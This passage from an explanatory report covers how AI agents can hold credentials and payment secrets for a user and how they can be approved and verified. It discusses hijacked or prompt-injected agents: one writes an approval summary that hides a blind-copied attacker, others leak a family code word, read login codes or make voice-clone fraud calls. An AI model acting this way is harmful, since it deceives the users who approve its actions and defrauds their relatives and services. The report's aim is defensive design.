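The unlocking key in step 4 protects Ana if a thief copies the custodian's storage, because the card details stay encrypted until her device helps decrypt them. Many vaults keep the unlocking key on the same server as the secrets.

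The airline doesn't have to change anything, since the custodian pays with an ordinary card. SUDP is harder to use with a website login. If the custodian logged in and gave the agent the session cookie, the agent would again hold something reusable. The custodian itself would have to change the booking, which is much easier at a service with a programming interface than on a website made for people.

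SUDP adds negligible computing time. In Yu and colleagues' test on one machine, it added 0.76 milliseconds to a request, with software standing in for the user's device. The demand on Ana's attention matters more, but they leave measuring it to future work.

### What SUDP guarantees

Yu and colleagues compare vaults, proxies, five token schemes and SUDP itself on seven security properties. In this table, "partly" means that a system relies on something outside itself or on an optional setup.

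| Property | Vaults and proxies (4) | Token schemes (5) | SUDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every use traces back to the user's approval | 1 partly | 2 fully, 3 partly | Yes |
| The approval covers one specific operation | None | 2 partly | Yes |
| Use stays within the approved number and time | None | 2 partly | Yes |
| Hijacking the agent doesn't reveal the secret | 2 fully, 1 partly | None | Yes |
| Stealing the stored data doesn't reveal the secret | 1 fully, 2 partly | None | Yes |
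| Reading the custodian's memory during use doesn't reveal the secret | 1 partly | None | Only with special hardware |
| A secret stolen in one period is useless in another | None | None | Yes, if the service cancels old secrets |

The vaults do best at hiding the secret, and the token schemes do best at recording who approved what. These schemes include the three-credential system of South and colleagues, which scores "partly" on the first property and fails the rest. The definitions are strict, and a system that fails them can still be useful. For example, a token for one booking fails the fourth property because a hijacked agent holds a working credential, but the token's narrow scope limits the loss.

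SUDP meets six of the seven properties without special hardware. It doesn't meet the sixth property because the custodian must have the card number in memory while it pays, so an attacker who controls the custodian at that moment can read it. Running the custodian inside a protected area of a processor would reduce this risk. The last property also depends on the service. Ana's card number may stay the same for years, and SUDP can't make a stolen copy useless unless her bank replaces the card.

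Yu and colleagues prove these results from standard cryptographic assumptions. They also assume that Ana's phone displays the operation correctly and that nobody has taken over the phone. The proof doesn't cover her judgement, so if she approves a bad payment, the custodian makes it.

### Hardware keys and signed mandates

SUDP protects the secrets that services already accept. The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, replaces them with something like a passkey for agents. A separate program on Ana's computer keeps the private keys in a security chip, with a different key for each agent and service.

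The design copies the passkey feature that defeats fake pages. The runtime, the ordinary software that launches the agent and controls its connections, reads the site's address from the live encrypted connection. The model can send a login request, but it can't choose the address that goes into the signature. So even if the agent treats a copied airline page as genuine, it can't produce a login that the real airline would accept.

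Ana sets the limits in a mandate that she signs with her passkey. It lists the services and actions she permits, the actions that need her approval each time, and an expiry time. She might let the agent view her booking and search for flights without asking, but require approval for any payment. When the agent tries to pay, her phone shows the payment, and her signature approves only that payment. For routine actions, the program signs without contacting her.

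Each signature also includes a counter that must keep rising. If somebody cloned the agent's key, the two copies would eventually send numbers out of order, and the airline would cancel the key.

A hijacked agent could still do anything the mandate defines as routine. Malware might also get the chip to sign a routine request, because most desktop operating systems can't prove to the chip which program sent the request.

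Ganesan has not built a full version, so no one has measured its speed, security or ease of use. Ganesan says the design would have blocked or contained five real attacks, including those on GitHub users and Nx, but this is a judgement based on incident reports. The airline would also have to accept the new signatures. For services that don't accept them, the program could obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model.

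Some companies already sell related products. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents.

### Splitting a key into shares

SUDP's custodian briefly holds the whole secret each time it makes a payment. Splitting the key among several holders can avoid this, so that none of them can use it alone.

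The classic method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in the equation of a straight line. Take 11 as the key and 5 as a randomly chosen slope, which gives f(x) = 11 + 5x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder. The three shares are:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Two points determine a line, so any two shares recover the key. From the first two shares, the slope is 4 − 16 = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 16 − 5 = 11.

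One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Somebody who knows only that f(1) = 16 can draw a line through that point for every possible key. If the key were 0, the slope would be 16, and if it were 3, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible keys matches exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely. Real systems use the same arithmetic with enormous numbers, so nobody can try every key.

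### Signing without assembling the key

Whichever computer combines the shares to rebuild the key then has the whole key and could keep a copy. Threshold signing avoids this because each holder uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and only those parts are combined.

A small example based on Schnorr signatures, a common type, shows how this is possible. To sign a message, the owner of a whole key would pick a random number k, calculate a number e from the message and a public value based on k, and publish k + e × key. The first two holders can produce the same result from their shares, because 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which leaves 11. Suppose e is 3:

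- The first holder picks 7 and calculates 7 + 3 × 2 × 16 = 103, which leaves 1.
- The second picks 9 and calculates 9 − 3 × 4 = −3, which equals 14 modulo 17.
- The parts add up to 15.

With k = 7 + 9 = 16, the owner of the whole key would get 16 + 3 × 11 = 49, which also leaves 15. Yet neither holder calculated 11 or saw the other's share. The random numbers hide the shares and must never be reused. Real protocols add steps to catch a holder who cheats.

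Cobo's *MPC model*, the documentation for a cryptocurrency wallet that uses multi-party computation (MPC), says that each party generates its own random share of the key and nobody ever assembles the full key. By contrast, MetaMask's *Multi-Party Computation* says that enough shares can either give the user access to the private key or produce a signature.

Another design keeps the whole key in one secure device, which signs only after enough people approve. It may look the same to users, but *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that an attacker who breaks into the device can bypass all the approvers.

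Threshold signing works only with keys that sign. Ana's airline password has to be submitted in full, so a group holding shares of it would have to rebuild it at every login. The same goes for a card number typed into a payment form. This is one reason the wallets that use threshold signing for agents hold cryptocurrency, where a signature is enough to move money.

### Who should hold the shares

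With three shares, any two of which can sign, Ana could keep one on her phone, give one to her agent's custodian and leave the third with a recovery holder, such as a relative or a company. Each pair then has a different use:

| Who signs | When they would do it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and the custodian | Ordinary payments | Ana approves without reading |
| Ana and the recovery holder | The custodian fails or Ana no longer trusts it | An impostor persuades the recovery holder that Ana's custodian has failed |
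| The custodian and the recovery holder | Ana has lost her phone | They can spend her money without her |

An early software library, *mpc-wallet-core 0.1.0*, divides the key in almost exactly this way, among the agent, the user and a recovery guardian. The agent needs either the user or the guardian to take part in every transaction.

*Guardian*, a research wallet, gives shares of the key to the agent, a program that enforces the user's policy, and a human. The agent and the program can sign together without the human, but the program signs only after its checks pass. The human can sign with the agent or the program to override the normal process or act in an emergency. Signing took a median of 1.1 seconds in a test on one machine, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

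Cobo launched a commercial agent wallet in April 2026. It has two pairs of signers, and both members of a pair must sign. The agent's computer and Cobo sign the agent's transactions, while the user's phone and Cobo sign those the user starts in the app. According to Cobo, the pair with the phone also handles high-value approvals. The user therefore isn't involved in the agent's everyday payments, which Cobo's software checks against the user's rules instead.

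Ledger took the opposite approach in June 2026. According to Vultisig, which promotes a competing design, Ledger's tools let an agent prepare transactions, but a human must approve each one on a hardware device. Vultisig accepts that this is secure but objects that most uses of agents can't wait for a person. For example, an agent watching for cheap flights overnight would have to wake its owner for approval.

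Whichever pair signs, the result looks like a signature from one ordinary key, so the recipient can't tell whether Ana or her agent started the payment. In the terms used for tokens, this is impersonation. Cobo keeps its own record, but the recipient doesn't see it.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

Per-use approval protects Ana only if she reads what she approves. People tend to stop paying attention after many requests, which is called approval fatigue. NIST's specialists compare it to attacks in which a criminal with a stolen password sends login prompts until the victim accepts one.

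Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, used to ask permission for many of its actions by default. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

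The testers may have been careless partly because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who click quickly may also see more prompts, so repetition may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. When Claude presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them. Users evidently read the plans, though they may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to safety.

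Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people more like Ana, with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails and purchases, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance.

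The 35 people who set standing rules did worst, letting through 148 of 245 unwanted actions, or 60%. Yan's comparisons imply a rate of about 40% for people who approved each action and 46% for the reviewing model. The model therefore did not have the clear lead it had in Anthropic's test.

In Yan's study, participants who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The difference could be because Yan's prompts described everyday actions instead of computer commands, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for unwanted actions. In ordinary use, nearly every request is legitimate, so people have less reason to stay alert.

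Evidence from working programmers supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by agents, and found that they came to approve it more often and scrutinise it less. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Approvals would also rise if agents improved and earned more trust, but those workers' accounts suggest that this isn't the only cause.

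Ana has the advantage of seeing fewer prompts. If her agent does 200 tasks a year and each includes one payment, she gets about four payment prompts a week, while programmers can get hundreds in one session. None of these studies tested people who see a few important requests a week, so Ana may do much better than the testers. She would lose that advantage if the agent also asked before every search and click.

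### When the summary is misleading

Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the agent writes the description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a hijacked agent that emails a report to the user's boss and blind-copies an attacker. The summary it shows the user for approval mentions only the boss. In the safer version, software separate from the agent creates the approval screen from the actual request, so the user sees both recipients.

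Fifteen AI models acting as approvers all approved the request when they saw the agent's summary, and all refused when they saw the actual recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from screens based on the real request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on those screens, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the rate would have been 2%.

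In another test, a simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when it saw the agent's summary and 3% when it saw the accurate screen. But the accurate screen also had a box for the agent's explanation. When the approver believed that explanation, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the box lowered the rate to 5%. No people took part, so the study shows how well an approver could detect attacks from the information it was given, not how often Ana would notice them.

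European payment rules already require something similar. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the payer must see the amount and payee during a remote payment, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. Approvals for agents need more than those two details, because if Ana approves only "$240 to the airline," the agent could still buy her a 5 a.m. flight.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In four of the eight systems where they could test this, the action could still be changed after approval. SUDP's signature would prevent that change, but a passkey doesn't display the data it signs, so Ana has to trust the app or web page that shows her the request.

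### Standing approvals

People tired of prompts tend to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain a command's effects contributed to 31.

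SUDP also allows standing approvals. Ana could sign an approval that lets the custodian repeat an operation without limit until the approval expires, which Yu and colleagues recommend for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. The custodian still keeps the secret, but a hijacked agent could repeatedly do anything the approval covers. Ana's inbox is a poor candidate for standing approval because it receives password reset links.

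A careless click also does more damage when it creates a standing approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. When the approver skipped reading 30% of the time, adding an "allow similar" button raised the attacker's success rate from 30% to 70%. The same button helped a more attentive approver, because the software limited the standing approval to the original recipient and refused the new one.

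Yan's participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions later. Participants in that group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

### Lost devices

If Ana loses every device registered with her SUDP custodian, nobody can unlock what it holds. She can register a second passkey on another device in advance, but then she has two devices to protect, because either can approve payments. The bank can issue a new card and the airline can reset a password, so losing the custodian's copy of those is an inconvenience, but nobody can reissue a cryptocurrency key.

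*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) treats the number of shares needed to sign as a choice between two risks, theft and locking yourself out. For illustration, suppose that each share has a 1% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss in a year, and that all these events are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance a thief can sign | Chance Ana can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| One whole key | 1% | 5% |
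| Any two of three shares | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three shares | 0.0001% | 14% |

Needing two of three reduces both risks. Needing all three makes theft almost impossible, but losing any one share locks Ana out.

After a loss, the remaining holders should replace all the shares. They can do this without changing the key by adding a random line that passes through zero. Adding 3x to the earlier example gives f(x) = 11 + 8x, with new shares of 2, 10 and 1. A thief who combines the old first share, 16, with the new second share, 10, gets 5 instead of 11. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) includes this kind of refresh in the routine maintenance of a shared wallet. Refreshing works only if the other holders delete their old shares, since any two old shares still reveal the key.

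### Persuading the co-signer

A hijacked agent could move funds without stealing a second share by getting another holder to sign. Cobo says that an attacker with one share can't move funds, which is true if the share is all the attacker has. An attacker who also controls the agent's computer could request a payment that the user's rules allow, and those rules would give Cobo's software no basis for rejecting it. The rules then limit how much can be lost, as a token's scope does.

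Adding co-signers doesn't help if they all rely on the same information. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) warns that a whole group can sign a malicious request if every member trusts one compromised approval service. Its design requires every group that can sign to include an honest member who checks the request independently. For Ana's payment, that member would check the amount, payee and booking against her signed instructions and ignore the agent's account of them.

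An AI model is a particularly weak co-signer if it sees only the agent's description, as the 30% catch rate shows. Persuasion doesn't work on a fixed rule, but the rule will approve anything within its limits.

The recovery holder may be easier to fool. The custodian and the recovery holder can sign without Ana, so an attacker who controls the custodian only has to convince the recovery holder that she has lost her phone. If the recovery holder checks by emailing her a code, her agent can supply it if it can read her mailbox.

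## Agents that answer security checks or vouch for a person

A verification challenge checks that the right person, or any person, is present. One example is the code a recovery holder emails to Ana. Services also use picture puzzles, security questions and selfies, and some families use code words. Agents can now pass many of these checks, but a correct answer from an agent is often weaker evidence than the same answer from Ana.

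### "I am not a robot" tests

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software. The airline might show one before it lets a visitor search for flights. Rijo (2026) describes the idea as economic in *Explaining CAPTCHA*. The puzzle takes a customer a few seconds, but it should be expensive for anyone running a program that opens accounts or copies pages by the thousand.

Software can now solve most CAPTCHA puzzles about as well as people can. In 2023, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues compared people's results with published results for bots. People solved 50% to 85% of the puzzles correctly and bots solved 85% to 100%, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. An attacker whose software fails can pay a service whose workers solve the puzzles by hand.

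Agents still have trouble with some puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA. When only the final answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most, 90%. Distracting material elsewhere on the page cut its score to 79%. For eight of the ten kinds, the researchers also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt. With this check, Opus 4.6's score on those eight kinds fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

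In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around things that agents do badly, such as following movement or dragging a piece into place. People solved nearly all of them. Leading agents, which passed some older puzzles 80% to 100% of the time, scored below 10%. A site also has to limit attempts, because if an attacker's agent passes 5% of the time, it has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50).

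The evidence on newer models conflicts. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a web game of increasingly absurd tests that the player is human. But it also describes how a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricts access to it kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired.

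When Ana's agent passes a CAPTCHA, the airline learns only that somebody was willing to use some computing time on it. This hardly matters for one flight search, which Ana would have made herself, but it matters when a service limits each person to one account or two concert tickets, because one customer could run a thousand agents. Such a service needs other evidence, such as a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without identifying them.

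### Security questions

The name of Ana's first pet is a weak security check because her relatives know it, and so does anyone who has read an old post or email that mentions it. NIST prohibits services from prompting users to set up security questions when they choose a password. An agent with access to Ana's mailbox could probably find the answer without her help, so a correct answer would show only that somebody has access to her information.

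If Ana's mother's maiden name leaks, it may help a thief get into both her airline account and her bank account, and she can't change it as she could a password. If a service requires a security question, she can make up a random answer for that service alone and keep it in her vault. The answer then works as a second password, which adds little security if the vault releases both at once.

### How two factors become one

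A code sent by text or email is meant to show that whoever entered the password also has a particular phone or can open a particular mailbox. This works only if the channel that delivers the code stays separate from the one used to log in. NIST rules out email for login codes. It allows a texted code to arrive on the device where the user is logging in, provided the device leaks nothing from one channel to the other "without the claimant's participation". NIST also requires the user to transfer the code between the channels, because this is better evidence that she is taking part in the login. The same reasoning applies to the code that Ana's airline emails her.

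If Ana's agent has her password and can read her inbox, the login goes like this:

1. The agent enters her password on the airline's page.
2. The airline emails her a code.
3. The agent opens the email and copies the code.
4. The agent enters the code, and the airline lets it in.

The airline records two successful checks, but Ana took part in neither. Anyone who controls the agent can pass both.

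For a sense of how much protection this removes, suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a thief steals Ana's password from somewhere other than the agent, a 1% chance that one breaks into her mailbox, and a 2% chance that an attacker hijacks her agent. The last figure is the earlier estimate for 200 tasks with a well-defended agent. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker can log in to her airline account is:

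| Who handles the login | If a password reset takes more than an email | If an email is enough to reset the password |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does everything | 0.02% | 1% |
| The agent has the password, and Ana enters the code | 0.04% | 1% |
| The agent has the password and reads the inbox | 2% | 3% |

In the middle column, letting the agent read the inbox makes a break-in about 50 times as likely. The right-hand column shows that an emailed code can be weak even if Ana has no agent. A thief who gets into her mailbox can reset the password and then read the code, so the mailbox is the only factor. These figures cover only new logins, and a hijacked agent can still misuse a session that Ana opened for it.

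Ana should enter the code on the airline's page, not in her chat with the agent. Otherwise, an attacker who has her password and has hijacked the agent could start a login elsewhere and have the agent ask her for the code. NIST's specialists note that MCP lets agents request more information from a user during a task, but that the protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

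Sending the code by text helps only if the agent can't read Ana's texts. Some phones copy messages to their owner's computer, where an agent might see them. Sending codes over the phone network is the only method NIST classes as "restricted". A service that uses it must offer an alternative and explain the risks, and should look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. NIST also expects families to share phones that receive codes, so a correct code may show only that somebody in Ana's household has the phone.

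### A voice on the phone

When Ana calls her bank, the clerk may take her voice and a few personal details as evidence that she is the customer. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that criminals have got into bank accounts by imitating customers with AI-generated audio.

People often fail to notice AI voice clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

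In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes 69% of the time when both were real recordings of one person, 59% when one was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, and 26% when they were real recordings of different people. The speakers were public figures, but listeners usually didn't recognise them, so the result applies better to someone who doesn't know the speaker's voice, such as a bank clerk, than to someone who does, such as Ana's father.

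*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a voice as evidence should consider synthetic speech whenever it is a plausible explanation. It is now always plausible on a call to a bank. A caller who sounds like Ana and gives the right details may just have a recording of her and some information about her, and an agent with access to her files could have both.

### A live selfie

A live selfie is meant to show that Ana's face is in front of the camera now. NIST requires services that use face recognition to check for fakes, such as a photo held up to the camera. It also recommends checking the camera itself, which helps catch software that imitates one. An agent has no face, so it could pass only by submitting a recording or a generated video, which is the fraud these checks are designed to detect.

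A phone can capture Ana's face while she is doing something else, so even a genuine face doesn't prove consent. NIST therefore also requires a deliberate action, such as tapping a button. If the agent can tap the button on her phone, it might complete the check while she is only glancing at the screen.

### The family code word

Suppose Ana's father gets a call in her voice. The caller says she has had an accident abroad and needs $2,000 within the hour. The National Cybersecurity Alliance warns on its website, Stay Safe Online, that about 30 seconds of audio and video is enough to make a convincing clone.

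The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase for checking who is calling. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* suggests asking relatives on the phone for a passcode, as an email login page does. A fraudster who has only Ana's videos can clone her voice but can't give the secret word.

The FBI also recommends listening closely to the caller's tone and choice of words, but this is less likely to help. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners leaned towards labelling voice clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices, but the listeners got no better at telling these voices from real ones.

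It is harder to say how often code words prevent fraud. The FBI cites no trials in its advice. Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* reports more than 9,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI in the first seven months of 2025, but that total covers nearly every kind of fraud. The case for a code word rests mainly on the reasoning behind it, which is sound as long as only the family knows the word.

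Even without an agent, a code word is like a password in that anyone who hears it can repeat it. A fraudster could call Ana in her father's voice, ask for the word "to make sure it's you", and then use it to deceive her father. Only the person who receives the call should therefore ask for the word, and the family should choose a new one after anybody says it on a call. A stricter version follows NIST's rule that each printed backup code works only once. The family could keep a card of ten words and cross each one off after use.

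An agent that stores the word creates new ways for it to leak. Kim and colleagues list leaks of private data among the risks of giving an agent a lasting memory. An injected instruction might get Ana's agent to reveal the word. If the agent answers her phone, a caller imitating her father's voice could say he has forgotten the word, and an agent built to be helpful might tell him.

A hijacked agent that can make calls could carry out the whole fraud. It might have recordings of Ana, her father's number and the details of her trip, so it could call him in her voice, name the right city and give the family's code word. He would probably trust that call more than if the family had never agreed on a code word.

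The agent can also learn the word by accident, for instance from a family group chat or a phone call transcript. The family should choose the word in person and keep it out of messages, notes and password vaults that an agent can open.

Ana's father might want an agent of his own to screen calls and check the word for him. It could store a scrambled version, as a careful website does with passwords, but short words are easy to guess. If the family picked one of 10,000 common words, a caller with a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. Somebody who copies the scrambled version can try all 10,000 on a computer, so Ana's father should ask for the word himself.

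Ana's agent doesn't need the word for ordinary errands. If it calls her father to say her flight is late, it can introduce itself as her agent, and he loses nothing if the message is false. If a caller wants money, he can hang up and call Ana on the number he already has, much as the FBI advises when a caller claims to be from a bank. This works only if Ana herself answers, so an agent that picks up her phone should say it is an agent and should not confirm an emergency on her behalf.

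### What an agent's word is worth

Suppose Ana's agent calls the airline and says, "This is Ana." Any program can say that, so the airline can't tell from the statement alone whether it's true. Giving her booking reference shows only that the caller has it. The agent would be more honest if it said "I'm calling for Ana," but the airline would find that no easier to check.

The airline can check a signed statement that authorizes only one request, such as this flight change. Ana could sign it beforehand or approve the request on her phone during the call.

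A signature shows who approved a statement but not whether it is true. That is enough for consent, because the airline only needs to know that Ana agreed. If she signs a statement that she is over 65 to get a discount, the airline still has only her claim. It needs a signature from somebody who has checked her age, such as a government office. The agent can deliver either statement, but its own assurance doesn't make the statement more reliable.

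### Agents that call companies

Companies have begun to build ways for agents to use their services, though mostly through software connections rather than phone calls. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa, Stripe, DoorDash and others have released command-line tools for agents. It also reports that about a quarter of developers now design programming interfaces mainly for agents, and that more than half of them cite unauthorised agent access as a security concern.

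A company could similarly handle calls according to what the caller wants. It could tell any caller its opening hours, let an agent change a booking once Ana approves on her phone, and insist on speaking to her before changing her address. To do this, it has to know when it is talking to an agent.

An agent that phones a bank for a customer, Ana, should say at the start that it is an AI calling for her, and it should not use a copy of her voice. If a clerk asks, "Do you agree to this charge?" and an undeclared agent says yes, the bank will record Ana's consent when she may know nothing about the charge. The main argument against having agents identify themselves is that staff may hang up, which would hurt customers who use an agent because they can't speak clearly or wait on hold for an hour. The agent doesn't have to say why Ana uses it, since the reason may be a private medical matter.

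The situation is different when a customer who has lost their speech types words for a synthetic voice to read out. The voice is artificial, but the customer is on the call and makes every decision, so the consent is real.

### When an agent may answer

Some checks obstruct honest customers more than they stop attackers. A blind customer can't solve a picture puzzle, and someone with a tremor may not be able to drag a piece into place, while an attacker can pay to have both done. A private website doesn't have to offer the alternatives that NIST requires. *AgentBay* (2025) reports that letting a person take over the steps an agent found hard, including CAPTCHAs, raised success rates above 95% and took that person 15 to 30 seconds on average. Ana can easily spare that time, but handing over a step doesn't help someone who can't complete it.

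An agent can fairly answer a security check if what the service needs to establish would still be true. A blind customer sitting at the computer can let an agent solve a puzzle that checks for a human visitor, because a human is there. If the agent solved the same puzzle while the customer slept, it would be giving a false answer. The agent also shouldn't store any answer that would let someone who hijacks it pass as the user elsewhere.

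| Check | What has to be true | When an agent may answer |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA before a search | The visitor isn't flooding the site | For searches the user would have made anyway, unless the site bans agents |
| CAPTCHA before opening an account | A real person wants this account | While the user is present, for one account of their own |
| Security question | The user knows something private | Only by having a vault fill in a random answer made for that service |
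| Code by text or email | The user is taking part in this login | Never |
| A bank's request for consent by phone | The customer agrees to this request | Never, though it can pass on the customer's signed approval |
| Live selfie | The user is present and agrees | Never |
| Family code word | The caller is the relative they claim to be | Never |

Following the rows marked "never" would shut some people out of their accounts. Somebody who can't read or type a code needs the service to offer another method, such as a passkey approved with a fingerprint or a separate login for a helper they have chosen. If the service offers neither, letting an agent read the code may be better than losing access to the account. The account then has one factor protecting it instead of two, which is a good reason to have the codes sent to a separate mailbox.

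## Proving that a real person stands behind an agent

Suppose Ana also wants to go to a concert, and the ticket seller allows two tickets per person. The seller needs to know that her agent is buying for a real person who hasn't already had two tickets. A CAPTCHA can't show that, and checking passports would collect buyers' names and much else the seller doesn't need.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential for proving that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. Without revealing who she is, the holder can prove to a service that her credential is valid and that she hasn't used it there before. Services can't use the credential to link her activity on different sites, even if they pool their records with the issuer's. The scheme relies on the fact that AI systems can't pass as people offline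 or forge strong cryptography.

### Getting, using and replacing a credential

To give Ana only one credential, the issuer has to recognise her if she applies again. It can rely on a document she already has, such as a passport or tax number. It can scan part of her body, such as an iris, and compare the scan with those of earlier applicants. Or it can ask people it already trusts to vouch for her, though someone with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

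In one version that Adler and colleagues sketch, Ana has a private key that only she knows and a matching public key. The issuer checks her tax number, records that it has been used, and lets her add one public key to a list of valid keys. The issuer doesn't have to record which public key is hers, but it must also avoid revealing this by accident, for instance by logging when each key was added.

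To buy tickets, Ana's phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it shows that she has a private key matching one of the keys on the list. The seller can check the proof but can't tell which key is hers.

Credentials also need an expiry date, or a regular check that the original owner still has them, because owners sell them or have them stolen. A credential stolen on a random day has six months left on average if it lasts a year, and 15 days if it lasts 30 days. However, owners have to renew short-lived credentials more often.

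If Ana loses her phone, an issuer that never recorded which key is hers can't cancel it. If the issuer gives her a new credential, the old one still works, so anybody could get a second credential by pretending to have lost a phone. The issuer could give her backup codes in advance, or keep an encrypted record of which key is hers, though that record would reduce her privacy somewhat. It could also make her wait for a new credential until the old one expires. If her wallet had split the key into shares, as some do, she could recover the original key.

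### A different pseudonym for each service

The seller still has to notice if Ana comes back for two more tickets. Her phone therefore calculates a pseudonym from her private key, s, and the name of the service:

- p₁ = H(s, "tickets.example")
- p₂ = H(s, "forum.example")

H is a hash, so the same inputs always give the same result. The ticket seller sees p₁ every time Ana visits, and the forum sees p₂. Neither can compute s from its pseudonym, so they can't tell that the two pseudonyms belong to one person. The zero-knowledge proof has to cover this calculation too, or Ana could invent a new pseudonym for each purchase. Cryptographers call such a pseudonym a nullifier. The idea comes from digital cash, where it stops people from spending a coin twice.

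A service that allows each person k accounts can add a counter, i, and accept H(s, service, i) for any i from 1 to k. If k = 3, Ana can have three accounts, and even the service can't tell that they belong to the same person.

World ID, the largest system of this kind, works in a similar way. The project, formerly called Worldcoin, explains in its 2025 developer documentation that each application receives its own nullifier and that applications can't link these nullifiers even if they collude. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* shows that the calculation of a nullifier can also include an action, so one company could count votes and free samples separately.

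The pseudonyms hide Ana only if nobody can guess s. If her phone used her nine-digit tax number as s, a service could calculate the pseudonyms for all one billion possible numbers and see which one matched hers. Ethereum IPTF, which publishes privacy designs for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a defence in which several servers hold shares of a second key. To calculate a pseudonym, Ana's phone sends the servers a disguised input and needs answers from enough of them. The servers must limit requests, or an attacker could use them to try every possible input.

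An ID number does have one advantage over a random key, because it keeps Ana's pseudonyms the same when she replaces her phone. A new random key would give her new pseudonyms everywhere and disconnect her from her old accounts. It would also let someone the forum had banned report a lost phone and return under a new pseudonym. World ID moved in April 2026 from a credential tied to one device to an account whose keys the user can replace, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

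### What the credential adds to an agent

Adler and colleagues expect a new kind of fraud in which an agent admits it is an AI but claims to work for a person who doesn't exist. They imagine an online marketplace where agents post listings and negotiate prices. With a personhood credential, an agent could show that a real person had sent it without giving that person's name. If the person ignored harm their agent caused, the marketplace could temporarily suspend the credential, and the person couldn't use it to vouch for agents there during that time.

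The marketplace could also see when several agents work for the same person. Otherwise, a buyer might send five agents to make very low offers so that the seller underestimates what an item is worth.

Counting people avoids having to decide what counts as one agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to make it unique, so somebody would have to define uniqueness by its model, operator and declared abilities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats an agent's owner as accountable for it. Ana could start a thousand copies of her agent, but under a per-person limit they would still get only two tickets in total.

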